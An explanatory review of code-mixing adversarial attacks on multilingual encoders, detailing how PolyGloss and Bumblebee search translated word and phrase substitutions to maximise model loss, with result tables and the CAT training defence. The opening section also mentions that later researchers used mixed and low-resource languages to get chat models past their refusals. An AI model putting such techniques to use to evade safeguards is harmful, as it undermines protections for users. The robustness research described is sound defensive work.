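# Code-mixing attacks on multilingual language models: PolyGloss, Bumblebee and what followed

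## Code-mixing and how multilingual models were tested before 2021

Code-mixing is the use of words or phrases from two or more languages in one sentence. It is common in multilingual communities, especially in casual conversation, text messages and social media. Language models that cover about a hundred languages arrived at the end of the 2010s, and their developers tested them almost entirely on text in one language at a time. *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021) showed that models that scored well on such text got most test items wrong after a search procedure translated some of the words into other languages. From 2023 onward, other researchers used mixed languages, and languages with little training data, to get chat models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

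### Mixed sentences and the people who produce them

One of the real examples that Tan and Joty reprint comes from Kalika Bali and colleagues' 2014 study of Facebook posts: "the party workers [will] come with me without virodh". *Virodh* is Hindi for protest or objection. English is the matrix language of this sentence because it supplies the grammar and most of the words, and Hindi is the embedded language because the writer borrows from it. The writer spelled the Hindi word in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, Hindi's usual script. People who mix languages often do this, and they have no standard spelling to follow.

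Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. Tan and Joty use "code-switching" only for changes of language between sentences. In their survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction but add that authors often use the two terms interchangeably.

Most people who mix languages are bilingual, as Tan and Joty point out, so a natural mixed sentence usually draws on two languages. Some sentences mix three, and Tan and Joty's examples include directions to a church in a mix of Sarnami, Sranan and Dutch, all spoken in Suriname. The attacks of 2021 could draw on a dozen or more languages for a single sentence, and even people who speak many languages may not mix so many in one sentence when they write.

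In *Beyond Bilingual* (November 2026), Bush, Minnaar and colleagues observed 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba). Each student had two five-minute typed conversations with a chatbot, the first about university life and the second about local food and culture, and could use any language at any point. The students mostly changed languages between messages. Only 13 of their 479 messages contained more than one language, and the share ranged from 1.6% to 3.2% depending on the conversation and the chatbot. Twelve of the 13 paired English with one other language, and one paired Dutch with Papiamentu.

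The setting probably reduced mixing. The chatbot opened every conversation in English, and Bush and colleagues had instructed it to answer entirely in the language of the student's latest message. The messages were also short, averaging between about six and eleven words, which leaves little room for a second language. Friends talking to each other may behave quite differently. Still, these students use four languages daily, and when they mixed languages, they mixed only two. A test sentence with words from five languages is therefore best treated as a stress test of a model, and only loosely represents what its users will type.

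### The encoders

Tan and Joty attacked multilingual encoders. An encoder turns a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small classifier on top computes an answer from them. Developers first pretrain the network by hiding some of the words in a very large body of unlabelled text and training it to predict them. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of one task.

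Google's mBERT is the oldest of the three encoders in the 2021 experiments. Its developers pretrained it on Wikipedia pages in 104 languages, with one shared vocabulary of word pieces (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019, *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*). The input has no marker for its language, and the training has no explicit mechanism for giving a word and its translation similar vectors.

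Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook introduced XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). They replaced Wikipedia as the training data with more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages, and trained a base model with 270 million parameters and a large one with 550 million. The text included about 300 gigabytes of English but only 1.6 gigabytes of Swahili. They also dropped the language labels that an earlier model had attached to its input and wrote that this lets XLM-R handle code-switching better, but none of the four benchmarks in the paper tests this.

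Microsoft's Unicoder (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2019) adds three pretraining tasks that explicitly tie languages together, such as classifying paraphrases across languages. The original version handled 15 languages. Tan and Joty probably used a later version, because they describe all their encoders as pretrained on more than 100 languages and took their Unicoder settings from *XGLUE* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark paper that extended the model.

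### Train in English, test in fifteen languages

Labelled data is expensive, and most languages have very little of it. Developers usually get around this with cross-lingual transfer, fine-tuning an encoder on a task in one language, nearly always English, and then using it in others. This can work even between languages with different scripts. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, and it then labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly without any labelled examples in Devanagari. Accuracy was only 49% when transferring from English to Japanese, which has a different word order.

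Multilingual models were usually tested on natural language inference (NLI), in which a model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave." The English training data came from MNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced this corpus of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Its training portion has 392,702 pairs, split almost equally among the three labels.

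For the test, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, had crowd workers write 7,500 new English pairs by the same procedure and hired translators to put them into fourteen other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. The test set contains 5,010 of these pairs, each in all fifteen languages. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, and each translated pair kept its English label. Because a translation could shift the meaning and make the label wrong, two bilingual annotators relabelled samples. They agreed with the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, which suggests that translation made few labels wrong, at least in French.

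The table shows the percentage of XNLI test pairs that each encoder labelled correctly after fine-tuning only on English, as Conneau and colleagues reported in the XLM-R paper. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Encoder | English | Hindi | Swahili | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 82.1 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| Unicoder | 85.1 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| XLM-R base | 85.8 | 72.4 | 66.5 | 76.2 |
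| XLM-R large | 89.1 | 76.9 | 73.9 | 80.9 |

These scores are respectable, and the gain from mBERT to XLM-R is largest for the languages with the least text. But every pair in XNLI is in a single language, so the English and Hindi scores don't measure how a model handles a sentence that is partly in each. Two very different encoders could get the same XNLI scores. One might give *virodh* and "protest" nearly the same vector in any context, in which case mixing should do little harm. The other might handle English sentences in one way and Hindi sentences in another, with a classifier that happens to work for both.

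Because XNLI's translations are parallel, they also allow a harder test, in which the premise is in one language, such as Urdu, and the hypothesis is in another, such as French. Conneau and colleagues noted in the XNLI paper that this yields more than 1.5 million combinations, but they left the test to others. Karthikeyan K and colleagues tried a similar test in 2020 and found that mBERT's accuracy dropped significantly when the premise and hypothesis were in different languages. Each sentence was still in a single language.

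### Earlier trials on mixed text

A few researchers had tested models on truly mixed sentences before 2021, and their results differed. Pires and colleagues ran mBERT on a corpus of mixed Hindi and English, again labelling parts of speech. With the Hindi words in Devanagari, mBERT reached 86.6% accuracy after fine-tuning on separate Hindi and English sentences, not far below the 90.6% it reached after fine-tuning on mixed text. When the Hindi words were in Latin letters, as the writers had originally typed them, the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on separate sentences fell to 50.4%. The change of script therefore did much more harm than the mixing itself. Labelling parts of speech is an easy task, though, and much of it depends on the word itself and its neighbours.

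*Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multi-lingual Language Representation Model* (2019) tested mBERT on code-mixed reading comprehension. The researchers had no mixed data for this task, so they made some by replacing words in English passages or questions with equivalents from another language. mBERT's scores dropped on all of these datasets, although in the printed examples it could still find the right stretch of text. The method is close to that of the 2021 attacks. The large difference is that the researchers did not choose replacements to make the model fail.

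The first code-mixed dataset for natural language inference appeared only in 2020, in *A New Dataset for Natural Language Inference from Code-mixed Conversations* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues). Khanuja and colleagues took scenes in mixed Hindi and English from the scripts of 18 Bollywood films and asked bilingual crowd workers to write true and false statements about them. This produced 400 premises and 2,240 hypotheses, while MNLI has nearly 393,000 training pairs. mBERT scored 57.8% on this two-way choice, where guessing gets about half right. The low score may be partly due to the Hindi being in Latin letters, the sarcasm and multiple speakers in the film dialogue, or the very small amount of training data, so it does not prove that mBERT cannot handle mixed text. The researchers presented it only as a baseline.

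### Loss and adversarial examples

Tan and Joty took a different route, for which two ideas from machine learning are necessary. The first is loss, a number that rises as a model gives less probability to the correct answer. For a classifier the usual choice is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln(p)

Suppose the correct label for a pair of sentences is "entailment". If the model assigns it a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. If changing a word lowers the probability to 0.2, the loss rises to −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. The other two labels then share the remaining 0.8, so at least one has a probability of 0.4 or more, and the model picks the wrong label.

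An attack leaves the model unchanged and alters the input to increase the loss, the same quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model. The loss is a useful guide because it can rise before the answer changes. For example, a substitution that lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the model's answer correct but raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.51, so an attacker can keep it and look for another to add.

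The second idea is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. The alteration is supposed to keep the input's meaning the same for a person. If a swapped word turns an entailment into a contradiction, the model is right to change its answer, so the change isn't evidence of a weakness. Tan and Joty note that early word-swapping attacks often altered the meaning in this way and could make models look more brittle than they were.

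### From inflections to languages

In 2021 Samson Tan and Shafiq Joty worked at Salesforce Research Asia, and their paper also lists the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University as affiliations. A year earlier, with Min-Yen Kan and Richard Socher, they published Morpheus, an attack that changes only the inflections of English words, such as plural and tense endings. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) gives an example in which "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" becomes "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A person can still understand the changed question, but the question-answering model, which had correctly answered "2018", found no answer in the passage.

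Morpheus works through a sentence word by word. At each noun, verb or adjective, it tries the other inflected forms, usually fewer than five, and keeps the one that raises the model's loss most. It leaves each change in place as it moves on, and stops as soon as the model fails. This is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs only the model's output scores and no access to its inner workings. On questions with an answer in the passage, one version of BERT (the English model from which mBERT derives) fell from 81.2 to 57.5 on F1, a score out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. Random changes of inflection lowered the score only to 74.1, a drop less than a third as large.

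Tan and colleagues were motivated by fairness. About two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language, and Tan and colleagues argued that models trained on perfect Standard English would serve them badly. The same concern applies to people who mix English with another language, not only to those who inflect English differently.

The shortage of data was much worse for code-mixed text. Labelled mixed text is expensive to collect, and each combination of languages needs its own data. The fifteen languages of XNLI alone make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. So Tan and Joty built hard synthetic cases from existing test sets, using two attacks, PolyGloss for single words and Bumblebee for phrases. Gupta and colleagues still described natural, labelled mixed data as scarce in 2026.

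They borrow their argument for doing so from worst-case analysis in engineering. If a model performs well on mixed sentences that a search has made as damaging as possible, it should also perform well on the milder ones that people write, so its score under attack could serve as a lower bound on its performance with real mixed text. They call this a reasonable expectation and concede that their sentences do not fully model real code-mixing. The bound can only cover the kinds of change the search can make. In the trial by Pires and colleagues, Latin spelling alone lowered mBERT's score by 36 points, and these two attacks generally leave out that difficulty because they keep borrowed words in their native script.

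## The two attacks of 2021: PolyGloss and Bumblebee

Searching for the most damaging mixed version of a sentence requires a set of possible versions and a way to rank them. Tan and Joty rank them by the model's loss and write the task as

x′ = argmax L(y, M(x_c)), over all x_c in X

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, M is the model under attack and L is the loss. X is the set of mixed versions of x that the attack can build, and x_c is any one of them. "Argmax" means the item that makes a quantity largest, here the loss, so x′ is the version for which the model gives the correct label the least probability.

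X is usually far too large to try in full. If each word of a ten-word sentence can stay in English or take an equivalent from any of fourteen other languages, there are 15¹⁰ versions, or about 577 billion. Both attacks therefore use beam search, which goes through the sentence position by position and keeps only the versions with the highest loss so far. The number kept, called the beam width, was 1 in the main experiments. With a width of 1, the attacks settle each position before moving to the next, as Morpheus did with inflections, and need only about 140 trials for the ten-word sentence.

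### PolyGloss: single words from dictionaries

PolyGloss looks up each English word in bilingual dictionaries. Many words have several meanings, and the dictionary does not show which one fits. In French, for example, a bank that lends money is a *banque*, while the bank of a river is a *rive*. PolyGloss therefore keeps a dictionary translation only if it also appears in a translation of the whole sentence. If the French sentence contains *rive* but not *banque*, PolyGloss discards *banque*. This method needs only a translated sentence, not a database of word senses, and XNLI already includes human translations. The filter leaves only about one candidate per language for each word, and many English words have no dictionary entry.

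PolyGloss produced the sentence "He vardı yedi hermanas and no brothers in his family." *Yedi* is Turkish for "seven" and *hermanas* is Spanish for "sisters". Turkish uses *vardı*, roughly "there was", to express having something, but it cannot follow a subject like "he". The words more or less keep their meanings, but the sentence is not grammatical in any language. Other outputs are much milder, including one whose only foreign word is the German *nie* ("never").

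### Bumblebee: phrases from whole translations

Bumblebee uses a translation of the sentence into each embedded language instead of dictionaries. It runs a word aligner, a program that links each English word to its counterpart in the translation. From these links it extracts pairs of matching phrases, a method from older machine translation systems, and then searches over the phrases the same way PolyGloss does. Because a French phrase comes from a complete French sentence, it should already have the right sense and endings.

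Putting such phrases side by side can still break the word order. French puts most adjectives after the noun, so replacing the words of "red car" one at a time would give the ungrammatical *rouge voiture*. Bumblebee applies an equivalence constraint, a rule from linguistic work on bilingual speech. The constraint blocks a replacement from the same language as the previous word if it would disrupt the syntax of the phrase.

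In an example from Tan and Joty, the premise is "We didn't know where they were going" and the hypothesis is "We didn't know where the people were traveling to". XLM-R correctly labelled this pair as entailment. Bumblebee replaced "the people" with *les gens* and "were traveling to" with *allaient* ("were going"), and XLM-R then labelled the pair as neutral. The table shows how the search could have found this change. The first and last rows are sentences from the paper, but the two middle rows and all the numbers are illustrative.

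| Hypothesis | Probability of "entailment" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| We didn't know where the people were traveling to | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| We didn't know where *die Leute* were traveling to | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| We didn't know where *les gens* were traveling to | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| We didn't know where *les gens allaient* | 0.30 | 1.20 |

For "the people", the French phrase raises the loss more than the German one, so the program keeps the French and continues from there. The equivalence constraint allows *allaient* after *les gens* because French also puts the subject before the verb. Phrases can also stay in English, as the whole premise does here. Someone who reads both languages can still see that the hypothesis follows from the premise. *Allaient* is even closer in meaning to "were going" than "were traveling to" was.

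### Search against random mixing

The experiments used English as the matrix language and changed both premises and hypotheses. The table gives the percentage of XNLI pairs that each encoder labelled correctly. The language counts include English, and the PolyGloss columns are for the filtered version.

| Encoder | Clean, average of 15 languages | Random mixing, 15 | Bumblebee, 15 | PolyGloss, 13 | PolyGloss, 31 |
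|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 | 28.28 | 8.76 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 | 12.27 | 3.57 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 | 11.33 | 3.73 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 | 9.24 | 3.11 |

The random baseline chooses replacements at random from Bumblebee's phrases. It lowers XLM-R large's score by only about 5 points, while Bumblebee's search lowers it by almost 72. Most of the damage therefore comes from how the replacements are chosen rather than from code-mixing itself.

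However, the clean column understates the harm from random mixing. It averages scores over fifteen languages, including some on which the models score lower, such as Swahili, while the attacked sentences all start in English. Compared with the English scores that Conneau and colleagues measured, 89.1% for XLM-R large and 85.8% for the base model, random mixing lowers the score by about 14 and 20 points respectively. These drops are approximate because the two papers used separately fine-tuned models. For XLM-R large, the attack success rate hardly changes, from 89.75% to about 91%, but random mixing accounts for about a sixth of the total fall instead of a fifteenth.

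Tan and Joty call both attacks black-box, like Morpheus, but the search needs the model's loss, and therefore the probability the model gives to the correct label. Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, adapted the attacks to dialogue assistants and called this kind of access grey-box. Their term is more informative, because a developer testing a model has the loss, but an outsider using a service that returns only an answer could not run these searches as written.

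### More languages, more candidates

Without its translation filter, PolyGloss reduced XLM-R large's accuracy to 6.06% on the thirteen-language set, compared with 28.28% with the filter. The unfiltered attack may have been stronger because it used wrong word senses and changed what the sentences meant, or because the filter left too few candidates. To test this, Tan and Joty kept the filter and added eighteen languages, using machine translations. Accuracy fell to 8.76%, which suggests that the shortage of candidates explains most of the gap. However, the machine translations may contain more errors than XNLI's human ones, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

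In an experiment with Bumblebee on XLM-R base, with Swahili as the only embedded language, widening the beam from 1 to 3 raised the attack success rate from 48.5% to just 49.7%. Adding French instead raised it to 69.1%, and adding Spanish as well raised it to 75.7%. Both changes increase the number of model queries by about the same factor, so an attacker gains far more from adding languages. Even with all fifteen languages, Bumblebee took only 60 to 90 minutes to process the 5,010 test pairs on eight graphics processors.

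The models lost somewhat less of their performance on question answering. On XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions with translations into ten languages, Tan and Joty altered the questions but not the passages. The F1 score fell from 75.6 to 35.3 for XLM-R large, from 68.9 to 18.0 for XLM-R base and from 64.7 to 20.7 for mBERT. The relative drop may be smaller because the passages were unchanged and because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers.

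They also tested the spelling problem, which they had avoided in the main experiments. With Hindi as the only embedded language, XLM-R large scored 61.4% under attack with the Hindi in Devanagari and 42.0% with it in Latin letters. The base model scored 48.6% and 30.0%. XLM-R's pretraining data included some Hindi in Latin letters, but evidently not enough.

### Which languages do the most damage

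Sentences that mix English with one other language are closer to what bilinguals write. The next table shows XLM-R base's accuracy under Bumblebee for ten of the nineteen languages that Tan and Joty tried one at a time, and how much of the model's pretraining text was in each.

| Embedded language | Accuracy under attack (%) | Pretraining text (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| Turkish | 55.8 | 20.9 |
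| Russian | 54.3 | 278.0 |
| Indonesian | 50.9 | 148.3 |
| Afrikaans | 49.3 | 1.3 |
| French | 49.0 | 56.8 |
| Urdu | 42.1 | 5.7 |
| Swahili | 38.5 | 1.6 |
| Filipino | 37.0 | 3.1 |
| Vietnamese | 36.3 | 137.3 |

Mixing in even the least harmful language lowers the model's English score by about 30 points. Tan and Joty tentatively link the differences between languages to the amount of pretraining text in each. This explanation fits the languages with very little text, such as Swahili, Filipino and Urdu. Above about 20 gigabytes, the amount of text explains little, since Turkish does less harm than Russian even though it has a thirteenth as much text.

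They discuss two outliers, Afrikaans and Vietnamese. For Afrikaans, they suggest that the model benefits from the many related languages in its training data. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) supports this, reporting that XLM-R labelled 83.5% of XNLI pairs correctly in Afrikaans, against 82.9% in French and 74.4% in Swahili. Since the model handles Afrikaans and French about equally well on their own, it is unsurprising that they do similar harm in a mixture.

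Vietnamese is harder to explain. In the tests by Conneau and colleagues, XLM-R base did slightly better on pure Vietnamese (76.5%) than on pure Turkish (74.2%), yet under attack it scores almost 20 points lower on Vietnamese than on Turkish. Tan and Joty suggest this may be because Vietnamese uses Latin letters but shares little vocabulary with English, and because it places adjectives differently. But Turkish also uses Latin letters and shares few words with English. The word aligner may be part of the cause. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so an aligner can easily pick up half a word. In one printed output, "Everything I say is true" became "Tất I say is true", where *tất* is only the first half of *tất cả*, "everything".

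### Changes of meaning

Errors like this can make the original label wrong, and Tan and Joty concede that Bumblebee cannot rule them out. The aligner often linked "the" to a Chinese possessive particle, for example. They expect fewer such mistakes between languages with similar word order.

Translation errors can also be at fault. One hypothesis is "The lending fund doesn't get all the interest in some cases." Bumblebee's Vietnamese version uses *sự quan tâm*, which means interest as in attention or concern, while the premise has *lãi*, interest on money. The error probably comes from translating the two sentences separately, and a model that no longer predicts entailment for this pair is arguably right.

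The paper reports no systematic check by bilingual readers, so the share of such cases is unknown. Random mixing draws on the same phrases and does far less harm, which suggests that most of them are sound, but a search for the highest loss will tend to select the faulty ones. The filtered PolyGloss results are better evidence, because that attack uses no aligner and, on the thirteen-language set, checks every word against a human translation. It still brought XLM-R large down to 28%.

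### Do the models just match words?

Tan and Joty read their results as support for an earlier suspicion that these models rely on lexical overlap, meaning words that the premise and the hypothesis share. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) raised it in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, for which they trained small versions of BERT, each on "Fake-English" and one other language. Fake-English is English text with every character shifted so that it shares none with the other language. The model for Fake-English and Hindi labelled 79.3% of XNLI pairs correctly when both sentences were in Fake-English and 59.6% when both were in Hindi. Accuracy fell to 45.7% when the premise was in Fake-English and the hypothesis was in Hindi. K and colleagues offered word matching as one possible explanation for the drop and left the question open.

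In *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, Rajaee and Monz (2024) gave mBERT premises and hypotheses in different languages. Its accuracy on entailment pairs dropped from 61.3% to 22.3%, while its accuracy on all other pairs rose slightly, from 67.3% to 70.5%. They suspect this is because mBERT relies on words shared with the premise to identify an entailed hypothesis, though they also consider that it may be responding to whether the two languages are the same.

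The French example fits this pattern, since an entailment became neutral. But a simple count of shared words would not explain the change, because the proportion is nearly the same in both versions. Five of the nine words in the original hypothesis also occur in the premise, as do four of the seven in the altered one. The model seems to have lost the connection between "going" and a verb that means the same thing.

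A general drift away from entailment cannot explain the scores under attack either. XNLI has equal numbers of each label, so a model that always answered "neutral" would still get a third of the pairs right, but XLM-R large got only 8%. The search must also have made the model misclassify pairs with the other labels. In one example, the premise mentions two or three aircraft arriving in a week, and the hypothesis is "There are never any aircraft arriving." Bumblebee translated the negation into Chinese, leaving only "aircraft arriving" in English, and translated a few words of the premise into Russian and Swahili. XLM-R's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. The model may have matched the remaining English words and ignored the rest, or it may just as well have processed the Chinese but failed to interpret it correctly.

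The word aligner runs on XLM-R base, one of the models under attack, so that model's vectors are good enough to pair many words with their translations when each sentence is in one language. The attacks therefore probably work because the model handles a word poorly when the words around it are in another language, or because its classifier learned the task only from English. Poor representations of the foreign words themselves are a less likely cause, at least for the larger languages.

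### The lower-bound claim

Tan and Joty's claim that scores under attack give a lower bound for real mixed text cannot be strictly true. The search tries only a small fraction of the possible versions, and a wider beam found slightly more damaging ones. A more serious counterexample comes from their own Hindi experiment, in which XLM-R base scored 48.6% under the attack in Devanagari but only 30.0% under the same attack in Latin letters, which many Hindi speakers use when typing.

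As a looser guide, the bound is too low to be useful. A score of 8% on a task where guessing gets 33% does not help predict how the model will do with actual users. The attacked sentences are also quite unlike natural ones. Tan and Joty had bilinguals mix a few of the same test sentences by hand. For "Americans should also consider how to do it", the Hindi speaker wrote "Americans ko yeh bhi sochna hai ki kaise karna hai", which is a Hindi clause with one English noun. Bumblebee produced "amerikiyon chahiye ki also vichar kese to karna it", which changes language at almost every word.

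A more modest and plausible version of the claim is that a model that does better under attack will also do better on real mixed text. Tan and Joty support it with their earlier work, in which a system that withstood altered inflections also coped better with dialect, but they did not test it on natural mixed text in 2021. It also remains difficult to check how realistic synthetic sentences are. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of code-mixing research, reports that existing quality metrics are unreliable on mixed text, so there is still no trustworthy score for filtering out bad sentences.

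## The 2021 defence: training on code-mixed sentences

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which a developer runs the attack on the training set and trains the model on the altered examples with their original labels. At the speed it reached on XNLI's test pairs, Bumblebee would take three to five days to attack all of MNLI's training pairs once. The altered examples would also go out of date during training, because each one targets the model as it was when the attack ran. Repeating the attack for each of ten passes through the data would take more than a month.

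Tan and Joty avoid the search with code-mixed adversarial training (CAT), which mixes the training sentences at random. It takes only the frequency of each language from the attacks.

### How CAT mixes a sentence

CAT first works out each language's share of the successful attacks:

f_i = l_i / Σ_j l_j

Here l_i is the number of replacements from language i in those attacks, and the sum runs over all the embedded languages. CAT then draws languages with these probabilities, so the languages that supplied the most replacements in the attacks appear most often in training.

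For each training sentence, the program draws n languages, translates the sentence into them, aligns the words and extracts matching phrases, as Bumblebee does. It then makes k mixed copies of the sentence, each time replacing each phrase with probability ρ. It draws languages separately for the premise and the hypothesis, which adds variety.

As an invented example, suppose the successful attacks contain 1,000 borrowed phrases, of which 500 are Swahili, 300 Urdu and 200 French. The shares are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the sentence "The children were playing in the garden", the program draws two languages, which happen to be Swahili and French. If the sentence has three replaceable phrases and ρ is 0.5, three of the copies might be:

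- *Watoto* were playing *dans le jardin*
- The children *jouaient* in the garden
- The children were playing in the garden

The last copy is unchanged, which happens one time in eight when there are three phrases. Real output is often messier. One printed example, "because a lot trong số họ are are similar", contains the Vietnamese for "of them" and repeats "are". Gupta and colleagues advise filtering synthetic mixed text before training on it, because a small filtered set can work better than a large unfiltered one, but CAT has no such filter.

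Tan and Joty tested CAT on natural language inference with XLM-R base, setting n to 2, ρ to 0.5 and k to 9. Their original model made ten passes over the English training data. With CAT, each pair has nine mixed copies plus the original, and the model makes one pass over this larger set. Both models train for about 60,000 steps. A random copy may not fool the model, but the model trains on up to ten versions of each pair instead of the same version ten times.

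Counting only training steps leaves out the work of preparing the data. Using two languages per sentence requires about 1.6 million translations, each of which must be aligned, and alignment is the most demanding step. XNLI comes with machine translations of the whole training set, so the experiment probably needed no new translation. A developer using a different dataset would have to translate it first.

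### Accuracy after training

The comparison includes three other versions of XLM-R base. The first is the original model, trained only on English. The second, translate-train-n, is trained on the English pairs and their full translations into the languages that CAT drew, with no mixing inside sentences. The third uses a domain adversarial neural network (DANN), a 2016 method that trains a second classifier to recognise a sentence's language and trains the encoder to produce vectors that make this difficult. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model labelled correctly.

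| Test | English only | Translate-train-n | DANN | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered XNLI | 74.06 | 77.25 | 51.86 | 77.10 |
| Premise and hypothesis in different languages | 66.09 | 72.01 | 35.10 | 75.46 |
| Old Bumblebee sentences, 15 languages | 3.53 | 29.44 | 33.45 | 50.21 |
| New attack, 15 languages | 3.53 | 7.04 | 6.54 | 12.63 |
| New attack, Swahili | 38.54 | 50.53 | 16.02 | 58.58 |
| New attack, Hindi and Urdu | 29.12 | 40.63 | 17.52 | 48.20 |
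| New attack, Filipino | 36.96 | 44.37 | 12.05 | 49.14 |
| New attack, Indonesian and Filipino | 24.83 | 33.23 | 7.06 | 38.16 |

Translate-train-n is the most important baseline because it shows what the extra languages contribute without mixing. On unaltered XNLI, CAT beats the English-only model by three points, but translate-train-n does just as well, so this gain comes from the translations. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered data, but the mixing doesn't do so here.

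For the second test, Tan and Joty paired premises and hypotheses from different languages at random. The English-only model scores 8.0 points lower on this test than on unaltered XNLI, translate-train-n scores 5.2 lower and CAT 1.6 lower. They conclude that the first two models rely heavily on words shared by the premise and hypothesis, while CAT may have learned features that depend less on language.

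At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. CAT draws languages separately for the two sentences, so its training pairs often combine, for example, a partly Thai premise with a partly Greek hypothesis. If translate-train-n keeps both sentences of a pair in the same language, the test looks more like CAT's training data than translate-train-n's. A baseline trained on pairs of unmixed sentences in different languages would separate the two explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

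### Old attacks and new ones

CAT raised accuracy on the old Bumblebee sentences from 3.53% to 50.21%, but this gain overstates the model's robustness. The search had chosen those sentences to exploit the mistakes of the English-only model, and a newly trained model makes different mistakes. When Tan and Joty ran Bumblebee directly on the CAT model with all fifteen languages, accuracy dropped to 12.63%. Attacking the defended model directly is the proper test of a defence, because an attacker who can query that model will search for its particular weaknesses.

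Scores on the old sentences can be misleading. DANN scores 33.45% on them, better than translate-train-n, but a new attack using only Swahili lowers its score to 16.02%, less than half that of the model with no defence.

CAT helps only a little against the full attack. The attack success rate falls from 95% for the English-only model to 84%, and accuracy remains far below the 33% expected from guessing. CAT does better in the more realistic case of one or two embedded languages. Under a new attack with Swahili, it scores 20 points higher than the English-only model. Translate-train-n alone provides 12 of those points, and mixing adds the other 8. Translations account for roughly three-fifths of the gain in all four tests with one or two embedded languages.

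Filipino and Indonesian were in XLM-R's pretraining data but not in the data for CAT, and they belong to a language family that XNLI does not cover. CAT still beats translate-train-n by almost 5 points on both tests that use them, so the model has learned something about mixing that carries over to other languages. The sentences in these tests are all synthetic, and Tan and Joty did not test CAT on text written by bilinguals.

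### What the t-SNE plots show

Tan and Joty also examined whether CAT makes the model's vectors less dependent on language. They ran XNLI's sentences through the models one at a time, took each sentence's vector from the layer before the classifier, and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to points in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar ones close together. With the English-only model, the Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu sentences formed distinct clusters. With CAT, the languages overlapped much more.

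Distinct clusters are good evidence that the vectors carry information about language, but overlap is weaker evidence that they don't. A two-dimensional plot loses most of the detail in a long vector, so a classifier given the full vectors might still tell the languages apart. Overlap also doesn't show that a sentence is close to its translation, because the sentences of two languages can occupy the same region but be arranged differently within it.

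A retrieval test checks this directly by counting how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language is its translation. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) used both methods on about 21,000 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari, and a mixture of the two in Latin letters. They compared XLM-R with two models that other researchers had made by training it further on mixed text. Each model had to pick the right match from eleven candidates, and the table shows the percentage it got right, averaged over both directions.

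| Model | English and mixed | English and Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| Further trained, Latin letters only | 68.5 | 21.3 |
| Further trained, Devanagari included | 89.7 | 84.1 |

In the t-SNE plot for the version trained only on Latin letters, English and mixed sentences merged into one region. In the plot for the version with the best retrieval scores, they overlapped only partly, and the mixed sentences lay between English and Hindi. A worse-aligned model can therefore show more overlap. The middle row also shows that training on mixed text can damage the alignment between English and Hindi, in this case probably because the model was no longer trained on Hindi in its own script.

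A large improvement in retrieval may barely improve a model's answers. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models from scratch on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. When two-thirds of the text was mixed, retrieval between English and Chinese rose from 5.5% to 61.4%. Inserting random foreign words did not have this effect, so the inserted words had to make sense in context. But the average score on a set of language tasks rose by just 0.36 points, and only when the model saw word-level mixing first, then sentence-level mixing, and finally unmixed text. When the order was random, mixing made no significant difference. CAT's accuracy figures are therefore much better evidence that it works than its plots are.

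### Dialogue systems

Birshert and Artemova tested similar attacks and a related defence on assistants that handle questions about air travel. For "I need a flight from Moscow to Tel Aviv", the model must recognise that the user wants a flight (the intent) and fill in the departure and arrival cities (the slots). The output counts as fully correct only if the intent and every slot are right. They used mBERT and XLM-R models, some trained only on English and others on all seven languages of the dataset. Each attack mixed in one language at a time.

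For the models trained on all seven languages, fully correct parses fell from 83% to 14% when the attack swapped words and to 35% when it swapped phrases. Most of the errors were in the slots, as the models still recognised the intent 88% of the time under word swaps and 95% under phrase swaps. For the models trained only on English, fully correct parses fell from 60% to 5% and 10%, respectively.

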